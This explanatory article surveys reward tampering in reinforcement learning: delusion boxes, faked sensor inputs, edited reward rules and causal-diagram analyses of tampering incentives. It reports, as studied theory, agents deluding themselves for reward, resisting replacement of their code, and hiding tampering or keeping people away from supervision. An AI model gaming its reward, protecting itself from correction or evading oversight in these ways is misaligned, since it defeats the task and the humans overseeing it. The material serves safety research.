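# Protected observation channels as a defence against delusion boxes and sensory tampering

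## What it means to protect an agent's perception

Reinforcement learning is a method for building agents, usually computer programs or robots, that learn from the consequences of their actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over time it learns to pick the actions that bring the largest total reward. The designer chooses the reward so that a large total corresponds to completing the task. Textbooks treat the reward as something the environment supplies. In a real machine, an instrument has to measure the world and a program has to turn the measurement into a reward, so an agent that can influence the measurement can collect reward without doing the task.

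One proposed defence is to prevent the agent from tampering with its sensory processing, for example by fixing the camera in place, sealing the wiring, and storing the software that interprets the picture where the agent cannot write to it. How far this helps depends on how much of the path from world to reward counts as perception. The *observation channel* is everything that carries information from the state of the world to the agent or its reward function: the surroundings, the sensor and the processing behind it. A *protected channel* is an observation channel with a stated part that the agent cannot alter. A claim of protection must therefore name that part, because an agent that cannot tamper with the camera may still be able to change the surroundings the camera records.

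### From the diamond to the reward

Suppose a robot's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. A camera films the area, and the robot earns reward for every diamond that appears in the picture. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this task on a small grid. There are six links between the diamonds and the reward, and a capable enough robot could interfere at any of them.

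| Link | Normal working | One way to tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in the goal area | The robot brings real stones | The robot fills the area with cut glass |
| Light reaching the lens | The light carries an image of the area | The robot holds a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens |
| Sensor | The camera turns light into a digital picture | The robot rewires the camera to repeat an old frame |
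| Perception network | A neural network labels the objects in the picture | The robot changes the network's weights so that rocks get the label "diamond" |
| Belief | The robot combines the labels with its memory into an estimate of where the diamonds are | The robot overwrites the stored estimate |
| Reward | A program counts diamonds and outputs a number | The robot edits the program to output the maximum |

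Simple agents lack some of these links, and many compute reward directly from the latest picture. In a common example, a cleaning robot loses reward whenever it observes dirt, so it does well to shut its eyes. A *belief-based reward* is computed from the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead. With this kind of reward, the robot gains nothing by shutting its eyes, because darkness is no evidence that the dirt has gone. But a belief is also data in memory, as *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) points out, and a robot that can edit its own memory could write in whichever belief gives the most reward.

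Majha and colleagues also distinguish a stored value from the rule that produces it. The robot can overwrite its current belief, or it can replace its updating rule with one that treats every later observation as proof of diamonds. The same distinction applies to reward. Faking a reward value helps the agent for a single step, while changing the reward rule may keep helping it. Everitt and Hutter (2018) draw this distinction in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, where they catalogue ways a learning agent can go wrong.

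### Inside the sensor and in front of it

*Sensory tampering* means changing what the observation channel delivers so that it no longer shows what it was meant to show about the task. *Internal tampering* alters the sensor, its wiring or the processing of its signal. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and Hutter, a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that no crime appears. *External tampering* leaves the sensor intact and changes its surroundings. In another of their cases, a factory robot sticks up coloured tape in a pattern that makes the reward function register a finished job. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the term *delusion box* in 2011 for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

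It is hard to define exactly what counts as tampering. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for observing no dirt can point its sensors at the clean half of the room. Everitt and Hutter classify this as a case of misleading observations, since the robot has modified nothing. Every mobile robot also changes what its camera records when it turns around, and nobody would want to forbid that.

Everitt and colleagues deal with this by writing the observation as o = O(s; θ), where s is the state of the world. The parameter θ describes how the features that matter to the task (for the robot, the number of diamonds in the goal area) appear in the data that the reward function receives. Some variation in θ is harmless, such as when the robot turns its head. Tampering begins when the agent pushes θ outside the range the designer intended.

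The reference to task features is needed because a photograph placed in front of the lens does not change the relation between the complete state of the world and the picture. The camera still records whatever is in front of it. The photograph breaks a narrower relation, the one between diamonds and pictures of diamonds. Inspecting the hardware therefore cannot rule out tampering, since every component may work to specification while the channel no longer carries the information the designer wanted.

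*Reward-input tampering* is also distinct from *reward-function tampering*. The first changes the information that the reward rule receives and leaves the rule alone; Everitt and colleagues call it "RF-input tampering", with RF for reward function. The second changes the rule that turns observations into reward, and they also include interference with the rule's output. The two call for different kinds of checking. A reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so an engineer can run it on any input she likes. But the relation between diamonds and pictures takes a whole world as its input, and no engineer can try every arrangement of the room.

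Much of the literature uses *wireheading* for some or all of this, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats learned to press a lever that stimulated the reward centres in their brains. Everitt and colleagues apply the term to the reward function, whereas *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement process, as distinct from exploiting a badly chosen reward. The diamond robot also illustrates this distinction. If the designer's formula mistakenly rewards rocks and the robot brings rocks, every measurement is accurate and the formula is at fault. But if the robot brings glass that the camera cannot distinguish from diamond, the measurement has failed, even though the formula may be fine.

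### When tampering pays

An agent has an *incentive to tamper* when it can cause the tampering and the tampering raises the quantity it maximises. Everitt and colleagues use this test for all instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about as a means to reward. A robot that can't reach the camera lens doesn't meet the first condition. If a robot's reward comes from a weighing scale under the goal area, showing the camera a photograph doesn't meet the second, because it wouldn't raise the reward, but the robot now has a reason to lean on the scale.

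Part of this analysis can use a graph with an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects another. According to Majha and colleagues, an agent has no reason to fake its observations if its reward depends directly on the state of the world, with no arrow from observation to reward. They consider this unrealistic because any actual reward has to rest on some observation, and adding that arrow creates the incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that the graph can rule out an incentive when a path is missing, but an existing path shows only that there may be one.

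Faking observations can also put the agent at a disadvantage. If the robot navigates by the same camera that determines its reward, a photograph over the lens leaves it unable to find its way, and it may need to see to earn any further reward. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this deterrent, which is awkward for designers because separate cameras look like good engineering.

### Goals about the world and goals about sense data

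Designers usually value a picture of diamonds only because it indicates real diamonds. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives an example in which a person watches a plate and presses a button on seeing an apricot there, which sends the agent its reward. The designer intends the agent to get the reward only by putting an apricot on the plate. A capable agent has at least four other ways to get it: make a cheap fake apricot, take over the button, change what the button transmits, or take over the reward channel. All four give the agent the same input as a real apricot would, so an agent whose goal is that input has no reason to prefer the real apricot.

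*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an earlier paper by Everitt and Hutter, expresses the gap as r = d(ř). The designer cares about ř, the reward that the true state of the world deserves, but the agent maximises r, the reward it receives. The "self-delusion function" d depends on the state the agent has brought about. With an intact channel, d changes nothing, so r = ř. If the agent has modified its sensor to report 1 at all times, d(ř) = 1 for every ř, and the reward no longer contains any information about the diamonds.

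Sealing a sensor leaves the agent's goal defined in terms of sense data. If some sensor reading always matched the presence of the apricot, an agent that pursued the reading would also pursue the apricot. Arbital grants this but objects that such an agent succeeds only because its designers assumed that nothing could break the connection between the two. In practice, an advanced agent could put a television screen in front of the sensor. Adding a second signal that reports interference with the first has the same problem, because an agent whose range of action keeps growing will eventually be able to interfere with that signal too. Protected sensors could still work well against agents of limited reach.

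### Three kinds of defence

A designer can respond to a vulnerable link by making the agent unable to alter it, making the alteration worthless to the agent, or keeping the agent away from everything that affects it.

Locking perception is an "unable to alter" defence. Examples include read-only storage, an encrypted line from the camera, and a perception network whose weights neither training nor the agent can change after a given point. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends this general approach when it calls for architectures in which agents cannot come to control their reward signals. An engineer can check a lock without knowing how the agent plans. However, a lock doesn't reduce what the agent would gain from a false picture, so the agent has just as much reason to tamper with any link left unlocked.

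To make the alteration worthless, designers must change what the agent maximises. An ordinary learning agent maximises the sum of γᵏrₖ over future steps k, where rₖ is the reward it will receive at step k and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The alternative is to maximise the sum of γᵏRₜ(hₖ), where Rₜ is the current reward rule and hₖ is a predicted history of actions and observations up to step k. Rewriting the rule later would raise the rₖ that follow but would not change Rₜ, so the agent gains nothing by planning the rewrite. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on environmental goals, describes this as putting the reward function inside the optimisation loop, and counts it as a way around the easy version of wireheading.

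The history hₖ still contains observations, however, and today's reward rule gives a convincing fake the same score as the real thing. Everitt and Hutter conclude that observations are the only thing such an agent can still gain from influencing improperly. This is a large part of why perception deserves separate attention. A designer can remove the agent's reason to edit the reward rule and still leave it a reason to fake its observations, for example with a photograph.

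Belief-based reward and *decoupled feedback* are also meant to remove the gain from faked observations. Decoupled feedback is about an action or state other than the agent's current one, so corrupting the current situation does not corrupt the evaluation of that situation. For example, a supervisor in an office might judge a plan that the robot has only described, and a photograph taped up in the goal area would not affect the judgment.

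The third response is to keep the agent away from its sensors by changing its surroundings. The designer might put the camera behind a wall, or build the robot without an arm that can reach the lens. This is difficult in the diamond task, because the robot must enter the area in the camera's view.

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers. They prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper. A belief-based reward, however, works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. A designer who is unsure whether these conditions hold may well want to isolate or encrypt the observation channel.

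### The agent as the threat

Security engineers already know how to defend a sensor against outsiders. In *Artificial Id*, a preprint on long-running AI agents, Shkolnikov (2026) describes an attacker who alters an agent's trusted observations. He proposes authenticated channels, records of where data came from, and isolation as defences, but did not test them. Authentication shows that a picture came from the right camera and that nobody changed it on the way, but the camera may have been pointed at a photograph.

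If an outsider feeds false pictures to the robot, the robot will fail to find its diamonds, so both the robot and its designer benefit from a secure camera. They no longer share that interest when the robot itself gains from the false picture. The robot also has legitimate access to the scene, and the designer cannot ban it from moving objects in front of the lens because that is its job.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the oversight to standard reinforcement learning's assumption that the feedback an agent receives always matches the true feedback. In the paper's alternative model, a corruption function turns the true feedback into the feedback the agent receives, and its output can depend on the state of the world. Because the agent's actions change that state, they can also change the feedback. The agent and the feedback mechanism are parts of the same causally connected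 world, and they are separated only as far as someone has built a boundary between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares the usual theoretical agent to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. An agent in the real world has no such clean inputs and outputs, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

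Everitt and Hutter suggest going through the graph of an agent and its surroundings node by node, and asking of each whether it can mislead and whether the agent can modify it. For a protected channel, whether in a formal model or a trained system, the inquiry comes down to four questions:

1. Which links between world and reward did the designers lock?
2. Which links could the agent still influence?
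3. Would influencing them have raised the quantity the agent maximises?
4. Did the agent do it?

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its observations and whether it actually does so are separate questions. A robot may stand to gain from putting a photograph in front of its camera but never discover this, because its training was short or its planning weak. It may also knock the camera askew by accident and gain nothing. The absence of tampering is good evidence that a protection works only if the agent had some other way to tamper, a reason to use it and enough skill to find it, or if it tried to get past the protection and failed.

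## The delusion box: an agent with fixed code that still fakes its inputs

In a formal model, a theorist can assume that an agent has a way to tamper with its inputs and enough skill to find it, then work out whether the agent would use it. Ring and Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) for agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, but Ring and Orseau chose this idealisation deliberately, because only an incomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy, and its behaviour is the limit that computable agents can approach.

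### A box between the world and the sensors

The model splits everything outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, and at each step it produces an observation oₑ. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It runs a program d that turns oₑ into the observation o that the agent receives:

o = d(a, oₑ)

The agent writes this program. Each action a therefore has two components, a program for the box and an ordinary action on the inner environment. In the diamond task, the ordinary action moves the robot and the program determines what the robot sees. Initially, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two components, so it has to discover the box by exploring.

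In this part of the paper, nothing can modify the agent. Its decision rule, its way of learning and its utility function (the rule that scores how well things are going) stay fixed. The delusion box changes the input before it reaches the sensors, so the agent can fake its observations without interfering with the camera, the wiring or the software behind them. Securing those parts would therefore change nothing in this model.

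Under the formula, a photograph in front of the lens and a splice in the camera cable both count as delusion boxes. Locking perception removes the splice but not the photograph. The box in the formula can produce any observation, while a robot can show its camera only what it can print or build. This difference matters less for an agent that maximises reward, because it needs only one arrangement of the world that its sensors and software score at the maximum.

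### When the reward-maximiser uses the box

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and gives equal weight to the rewards of the next m steps. If it programs the box to replace the reward with 1, it gets the maximum at every step. But the agent isn't certain that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

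An agent that tries to use the box collects 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P(DB).

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it collects r. If not, Ring and Orseau credit it with 1, the most it could possibly earn. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

P(DB)·r + (1 − P(DB))·1 = 1 − P(DB)·(1 − r).

The agent is sure to use the box once the first value exceeds the second, that is, once P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)·(1 − r). Moving the terms with P(DB) to one side gives P(DB)·(2 − r) > 1, and so

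P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

| Expected reward without the box, r | Threshold 1/(2 − r) | Threshold if a world without a box also pays r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The more reward an agent gets from honest work, the more confident it must be that the box exists before it tries it. At r = 1 the threshold is 1, and the agent has nothing to gain from the box. For lower values of r, the formula gives an upper limit on the P(DB) at which the agent will start using the box, because both estimates favour leaving the box alone. The last column of the table drops the assumption that a world without a box gives the full reward of 1. If such a world also gives r, leaving the box alone is worth r in either case, and the agent should try the box as soon as P(DB) exceeds r.

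None of these thresholds stops an agent for long if it keeps exploring. Hibbard (2012) restates the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* and points out that exploration can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1. He adds that the argument works for any prior beliefs, so it does not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs.

The agent can overwrite the reward and let the rest of the observation through, so it doesn't have to blind itself. The previous section's robot, by contrast, could not navigate with a photograph over its only camera. Ring and Orseau compare the agent's behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and continues to receive information from the world.

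### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Agents without a reward signal can also use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau examine three such agents, and two of them use it. All three follow the same decision rule as the reward-based agent. The four agents differ only in their utility function and in how much weight they give to future steps.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Its utility function tests for the goal using observations alone. If the goal is to see ten diamonds in the goal area, the agent can bring ten diamonds or program the box to show them. Let P(DB) be the probability that the box exists, n the length of the shortest sequence of fake observations that satisfies the goal, and L the number of steps that honest work takes. Trying the box is worth at least P(DB)·2⁻ⁿ, and honest work is worth at most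 2⁻ᴸ, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ. If faking takes 3 steps and honest work takes 10, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or less than 1 percent. Because delay reduces utility so quickly, the agent will try the box even when it very probably does not exist.

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A box that always shows the same picture is easier to predict than the world. The argument that the agent will eventually find the box relies on the result that an ideal predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it settles on the true environment q, where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. This is because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. "The world contains a box" is a broader hypothesis than any complete description of the world, so it has a higher prior and takes fewer errors to learn.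 With a prior of 1/8, for example, it takes about 3 errors, compared with about 10 for an exact description with a prior of 1/1,024. The agent therefore comes to believe in the box while it still makes errors about the rest of the world, and it uses the box to show itself something monotonous.

Both of these agents have to replace the observation itself, so they do blind themselves.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* has the utility function u(h) = −ρ(h), evaluated m steps ahead. Here h is the history of actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the combined prior probability of all the environments that could have produced it. The agent does best when its observations rule out as many of those environments as possible. Watching the output of a program it wrote itself doesn't help, because every environment with a delusion box would return the same output, and ρ(h) would never fall below the combined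 probability of those environments. Real observations can distinguish between them, so the agent has a reason to leave the box in its original setting and observe the real environment.

The claim is only that this agent will not use the box consistently, so it may still experiment with it occasionally. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment will respond, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

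### Noise as a delusion

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can predict what the box will show. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) states that this holds only if box programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment. If the box could draw on true randomness, every picture of static would be a new and very improbable observation, so the agent could keep lowering ρ(h) by watching static without learning anything about the world.

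Later work on knowledge-seeking agents confirms this weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an agent that seeks improbable observations from one that seeks information about which environment it is in. The two coincide when every candidate environment is deterministic, as the programs in the delusion-box model are. They differ when there is noise, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that the first agent then gets distracted by the noise instead of telling environments apart.

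*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanies a browser demonstration of small, computable relatives of AIXI, includes an experiment on this. The agents started on a 10 × 10 grid next to a tile that produced uniformly random observations. One agent's utility was the negative of the probability it assigned to the latest observation, much like the formula in the delusion-box paper. It stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, as did a second agent that also valued improbable observations. A third agent valued *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty about which environment it was in. It explored normally because the random tile did not change its beliefs. The agents could not program the tile, but a delusion box with a random number generator would attract the first two in the same way.

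A knowledge-seeker that resists noise therefore probably needs the information-gain utility function. Even with that function, it does not pursue a goal such as bringing someone diamonds. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised, since designers want agents for many different purposes, and that pursuing its goal could still have unintended side effects.

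### What the three failures have in common

Reward, goal and successful prediction are all functions of what the agent observes, so control over observations is enough to raise each of them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows the alternative with two formulas for the value of an action a. A reinforcement-learning agent computes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a)·B(r | s)·r,

where B(s | a) is its probability of reaching state s after action a, and B(r | s) its probability of receiving reward r in that state. The sum runs over all states and rewards. An agent with a utility function u over states computes

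V(a) = Σ B(s | a)·u(s).

The received reward appears only in the first formula, so a device that changes the reward can make an action look better only to the first agent. Hibbard's model-based utility functions similarly score the agent's learned model of the world. But someone has to write u, which is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy.

The same paper proposes a compromise in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. In its running example, a chess-playing agent can modify its sensor so that it always reports a win. The agent then assigns a probability near one to the sensor reporting a win, but a much lower probability that the board position deserves that report. The design allows only actions for which these two probabilities match. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way values actions by their effects on the world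 and not by the reward they produce. The proof assumes that the two probabilities already match whenever the sensor is honest, and how to guarantee this robustly remains an open question.

Removing reward from the utility function is not enough to keep an agent out of the delusion box. The goal-seeking agent's utility function contains no reward, but the agent still ends up in the box because its utility depends only on observations. This is a warning for generalisations of AIXI that drop reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, but the agent still interacts with the world through actions and percepts.

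### Why proofs would not stop the agent

Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that even a *Gödel machine* would not prevent the agent from using the box. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes its own code only after proving the change beneficial.

They give no reason, but one is easy to infer. Programming the box doesn't change the agent's code, so there is no self-modification to check. Requiring a proof that every action is beneficial would not help either, because "beneficial" here means raising expected utility. Using the box raises expected utility for a reward-maximiser that is confident in it, and the threshold derivation is close to the required proof.

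*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a self-modification only if they can find a suitable proof. If such an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, and if it is too weak, the agent cannot approve obviously good ones. Solving this problem would make self-modification more reliable, but an agent with a utility function defined on observations would still favour a delusion box.

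### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, the agent's code would keep running even if the agent ignored the inner environment completely. The second part of Ring and Orseau's paper changes this by placing the code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, although an infinitely fast device outside the environment still executes it. Each action gains a third component, the agent's proposal for its own next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. The delusion box can change what the agent sees but not this returned code.

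For comparison, the paper introduces a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The paper then argues that an optimal reward-maximiser with a delusion box would behave identically in a simplified case where the only possible programs are the original agent and a "simpleton", which repeats a single action for ever and sets the box to output 0. The original agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step, but the reward drops to 0 if the simpleton replaces it, so maximising reward amounts to preserving the code.

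An ordinary diamond-collecting robot also has a reason to stay in working order, but it would accept some risk of damage for a large enough haul of diamonds. Once the box supplies the reward, the agent gains nothing from collecting diamonds and has no reason to take that risk. Because it altered only its reward, it still sees the world clearly and can anticipate threats to its code.

The goal-seeker has to replace its observations to fake its goal, but it may need real observations to stay safe. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. The prediction-seeker faces a similar conflict, since every look at the real world risks a prediction error. The knowledge-seeker must also keep its code intact to continue choosing sensibly, but survival doesn't benefit it unless it learns, so it keeps investigating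 the world.

Survival can be a poor guide to behaviour. The paper describes an environment in which one of two actions deletes the agent's code for one step, then restores it. Once a survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent would not find out.

The result also depends on how the designer scales rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, model death as the point at which the environment stops producing percepts, and prove that for a value-maximising agent this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If the agent knows its environment, it avoids certain death when all rewards are zero or positive, and seeks it when all rewards are negative. Shifting every reward by the same constant normally doesn't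 change an agent's behaviour, but here it can reverse it. The survival argument likewise requires that the simpleton receive less reward than the box gives. If the simpleton's constant output gave the maximum reward, the original agent would have no reason to resist replacement.

### What locking the code would change

If the designer stores the code where nothing in the environment can overwrite it, the agent is, within the model, back in the situation described in the first part of the paper. It no longer has to defend its code, so it has no reason to hide or to eliminate threats, which makes it safer. But it can gain as much from the delusion box as before. The box becomes more attractive to the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, because the danger of being overwritten was their main reason to keep looking at the world.

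Locking only the code would also leave other parts of a real agent unprotected. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observe that an agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change what the agent remembers even if its program stays the same. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also from 2012, they treat the agent as something the environment computes, limits in time and space, and can modify. An agent that depends on its memory, its processor and the box could still have reasons to resist interference with all three.

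The survival result also doesn't imply that the agent would want to rewrite its own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that the ability to do so is harmless if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

### How strong the argument is

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard comments that the arguments for the three agents that use the box look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument for the reward-maximiser is still easy to check, because it requires little more than an agent that maximises expected reward and a box that can supply that reward. The survival result is less well supported, because it generalises from a case with two possible programs.

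The paper assumes that the agent has explored enough to make P(DB) as high as necessary. Real learners may never explore that much. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen prior, even AIXI need not converge to optimal behaviour. *AIXIjs* demonstrates this with an agent whose prior made it nearly certain that traps surrounded its starting corner. It would lose 5 points per step for ever in a trap but only 1 per step by waiting, so it sat in the corner for the whole simulation, although the grid contained no traps. An agent like this would never find a delusion box or a diamond. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more, which also makes it more likely to find the box.

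The box also always works, and using it loses the agent no reward. The derivation can be extended to a box that, when it works, yields only 1 − c per step, where c is the reward lost by running it. The threshold then becomes 1/(2 − r − c). For r = 0.9, a loss of 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.91 to 0.95. At a loss of 0.1, the box yields no more than honest work, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. Making tampering reduce the agent's reward can therefore work if the task itself yields a high reward. It works less well when the loss is one-off, such as the effort of making a photograph, because the agent can spread it over many steps. A loss of 5 comes to 0.05 per step over 100 steps and only 0.005 over 1,000.

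The model also excludes supervision, since the inner environment has no access to the program in the box. In a real laboratory, someone might notice the photograph and switch the robot off. That risk would give the robot a reason not to use the photograph, but if it expected to avoid being caught, the same risk would give it a reason to hide the photograph or keep people out of the room.

Incomputability is less of an obstacle. *AIXIjs* includes a gridworld in which one tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the software can safely represent. In the thesis's standard setup, the best legitimate source gives a reward of 100 at a time. The agent, which plans only six steps ahead, searched for the legitimate reward until the tile came within that range, then went straight to the tile. Afterwards every action was equally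 good, and the agent did nothing useful. This is a single illustration with an enormous reward. The agent also headed for the tile before it had stepped on it, so its model of the world must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration confirms that a modest planner will choose to delude itself when it knows how, but it does not test whether a learner would discover the opportunity.

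## Pictures taped to the lens: reward-input tampering in a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues study a weaker form of tampering than a delusion box, which can show its agent anything. Their agent lives in a gridworld, a board of square tiles on which it moves one tile at a time. The only change it can make to its observations is to add a few fake objects. The board is small enough to work out by hand how much reward honest work and faking would each earn, and a diagram of causes and effects shows which kinds of tampering a lock on the camera would stop.

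### Four visible tiles

The board contains one diamond, one rock and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it and sees only four tiles, above and to the right of itself. At every step the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area and returns that number.

The agent can tamper with its view by visiting either of two special tiles. One adds a fake diamond to its view of a nearby tile, and the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped over part of the camera lens. The pictures stay on the lens when the agent walks away, so it can collect them in one corner of the board and use them in another. The lens has room for four, and if the agent tries to add a fifth, they all come off.

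Without tampering, the agent needs only a few moves to do the task. It steps up, pushes the diamond to the right into the goal area, and stops. The paper gives no totals, but they follow from the set-up if all four visible tiles lie in the goal area.

| What the agent does | Real diamonds in the goal area | Diamonds in the picture | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the diamond in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
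| Tapes up four fake diamonds and faces the goal area | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Pushes the diamond in, then tapes up four fakes | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tapes up four fakes, then tries to add a fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the lens is full of fakes, the real diamond no longer affects the reward. But the fakes take time to arrange, because the agent has to step on and off the special tile and then cross the board. Suppose this takes 12 steps and honest work takes 3. In an episode of m steps, honest work earns about m − 3 and faking about 4(m − 12), so faking earns more in any episode longer than 15 steps. In a shorter one, the agent would do best to stay honest even with an unprotected camera.

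Locking the reward function would not help, because it counts correctly throughout. Everitt and colleagues describe a companion gridworld where the agent can alter the counting rule. There, an optimal reward-maximiser changes the rule so that rocks count as much as diamonds, then brings real rocks and real diamonds. Making the agent judge its plans by its current reward rule would not stop it from taping pictures to the lens either, because that rule gives four pictures a score of 4.

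The paper works out what an optimal agent would do on this board and leaves experiments to later work.

### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues analyse the board with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond nodes for the quantities it maximises, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may directly affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

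Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the resulting position of the diamonds, O₂ the next observation and R₂ the next reward. As before, θ describes how the diamonds appear in the observation, so θ₂ includes any pictures on the lens. Two routes lead from the action to the reward:

- honest work: A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂
- tampering: A₁ → θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Both routes pass through O₂, which is the reward function's only input, so the function cannot distinguish a diamond that arrived by one route from one that arrived by the other.

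*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines exactly when an agent has a reason to influence something. The test changes one variable, X, to the value it would have had if the agent had decided differently, and keeps everything else about the situation fixed. If this changes the agent's expected utility under every optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. On the board, an agent that faces the goal area with four fakes on its lens gets a reward of 4. With a clean lens in the same situation, its reward would be 0, so it has an incentive to control θ.

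*Agent Incentives* also proves a rule for reading such incentives off the diagram. The rule covers a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy can count as one. A diagram *admits* an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one way of filling in the numbers behind the arrows. Without such a chain, the decision cannot affect utility through X, whatever the numbers are, but a chain does not guarantee an effect. For example, a reward function that gave a reward of 1 for every picture would have the same diagram as the one on the board, but its agent would gain nothing from fakes.

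A diagram can therefore prove only that an incentive is absent. The evidence that an incentive exists in the gridworld comes from the rewards in the table. The diagram also cannot compare the strength of two incentives, so it cannot show whether the agent would prefer tampering to doing the task without it.

A proof that an agent has no incentive to tamper also depends on the diagram being right, because each missing arrow is an assumption by the person who drew it. A designer who seals the camera but forgets that the robot could tape a photograph to the lens will leave out the arrow from the action to θ. Her proof that the robot has no incentive to tamper will be valid for the diagram, but it won't apply where the robot can use photographs.

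### What a locked camera removes

*Agent Incentives* makes a distinction that matters for locks, between whether an agent would gain from controlling a variable and whether it can. A variable has *value of control* if the agent could reach a higher utility by choosing how that variable behaves. This requires a chain of arrows in the causal diagram from the variable to the utility, but it doesn't require one from the agent's decision to the variable.

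A perfect lock on θ would delete the arrow A₁ → θ₂ but leave θ₂ → O₂ → R₂ in place. The agent would lose its instrumental control incentive, but θ would keep its value of control. If a technician later left the housing open, or the agent acquired a longer arm, the incentive would return at full strength.

Real locks protect only the part of θ that depends on the camera, its cable and the software that interprets the picture. The tape goes on the outside of the lens, so sealing the camera would not change the rewards in the table.

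The remaining influence is hard to lock because the agent needs it to do its job. Suppose the designer redraws the diagram so that S₂ describes the complete state of the world, including every photograph and the camera. The way the camera's output depends on S₂ then never changes, so the diagram no longer needs a separate node for θ. Taping up a picture now changes S₂, so it affects the reward through the same path as honest work, A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂. Deleting the arrow A₁ → S₂ would stop the tampering, but it would also stop the agent from moving diamonds.

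A guard rail around the lens would be a compromise. It would keep tape off the lens, but the rail would also need protecting, and it would not stop the agent from standing a picture up in the goal area.

### One camera or two

The agent navigates by the same observation that determines its reward, so the diagram also has arrows from O₂ to the agent's next action and on to later rewards. An agent that fakes its observation therefore sees less of the board, just as the photograph over the diamond robot's only camera blocks the robot's view.

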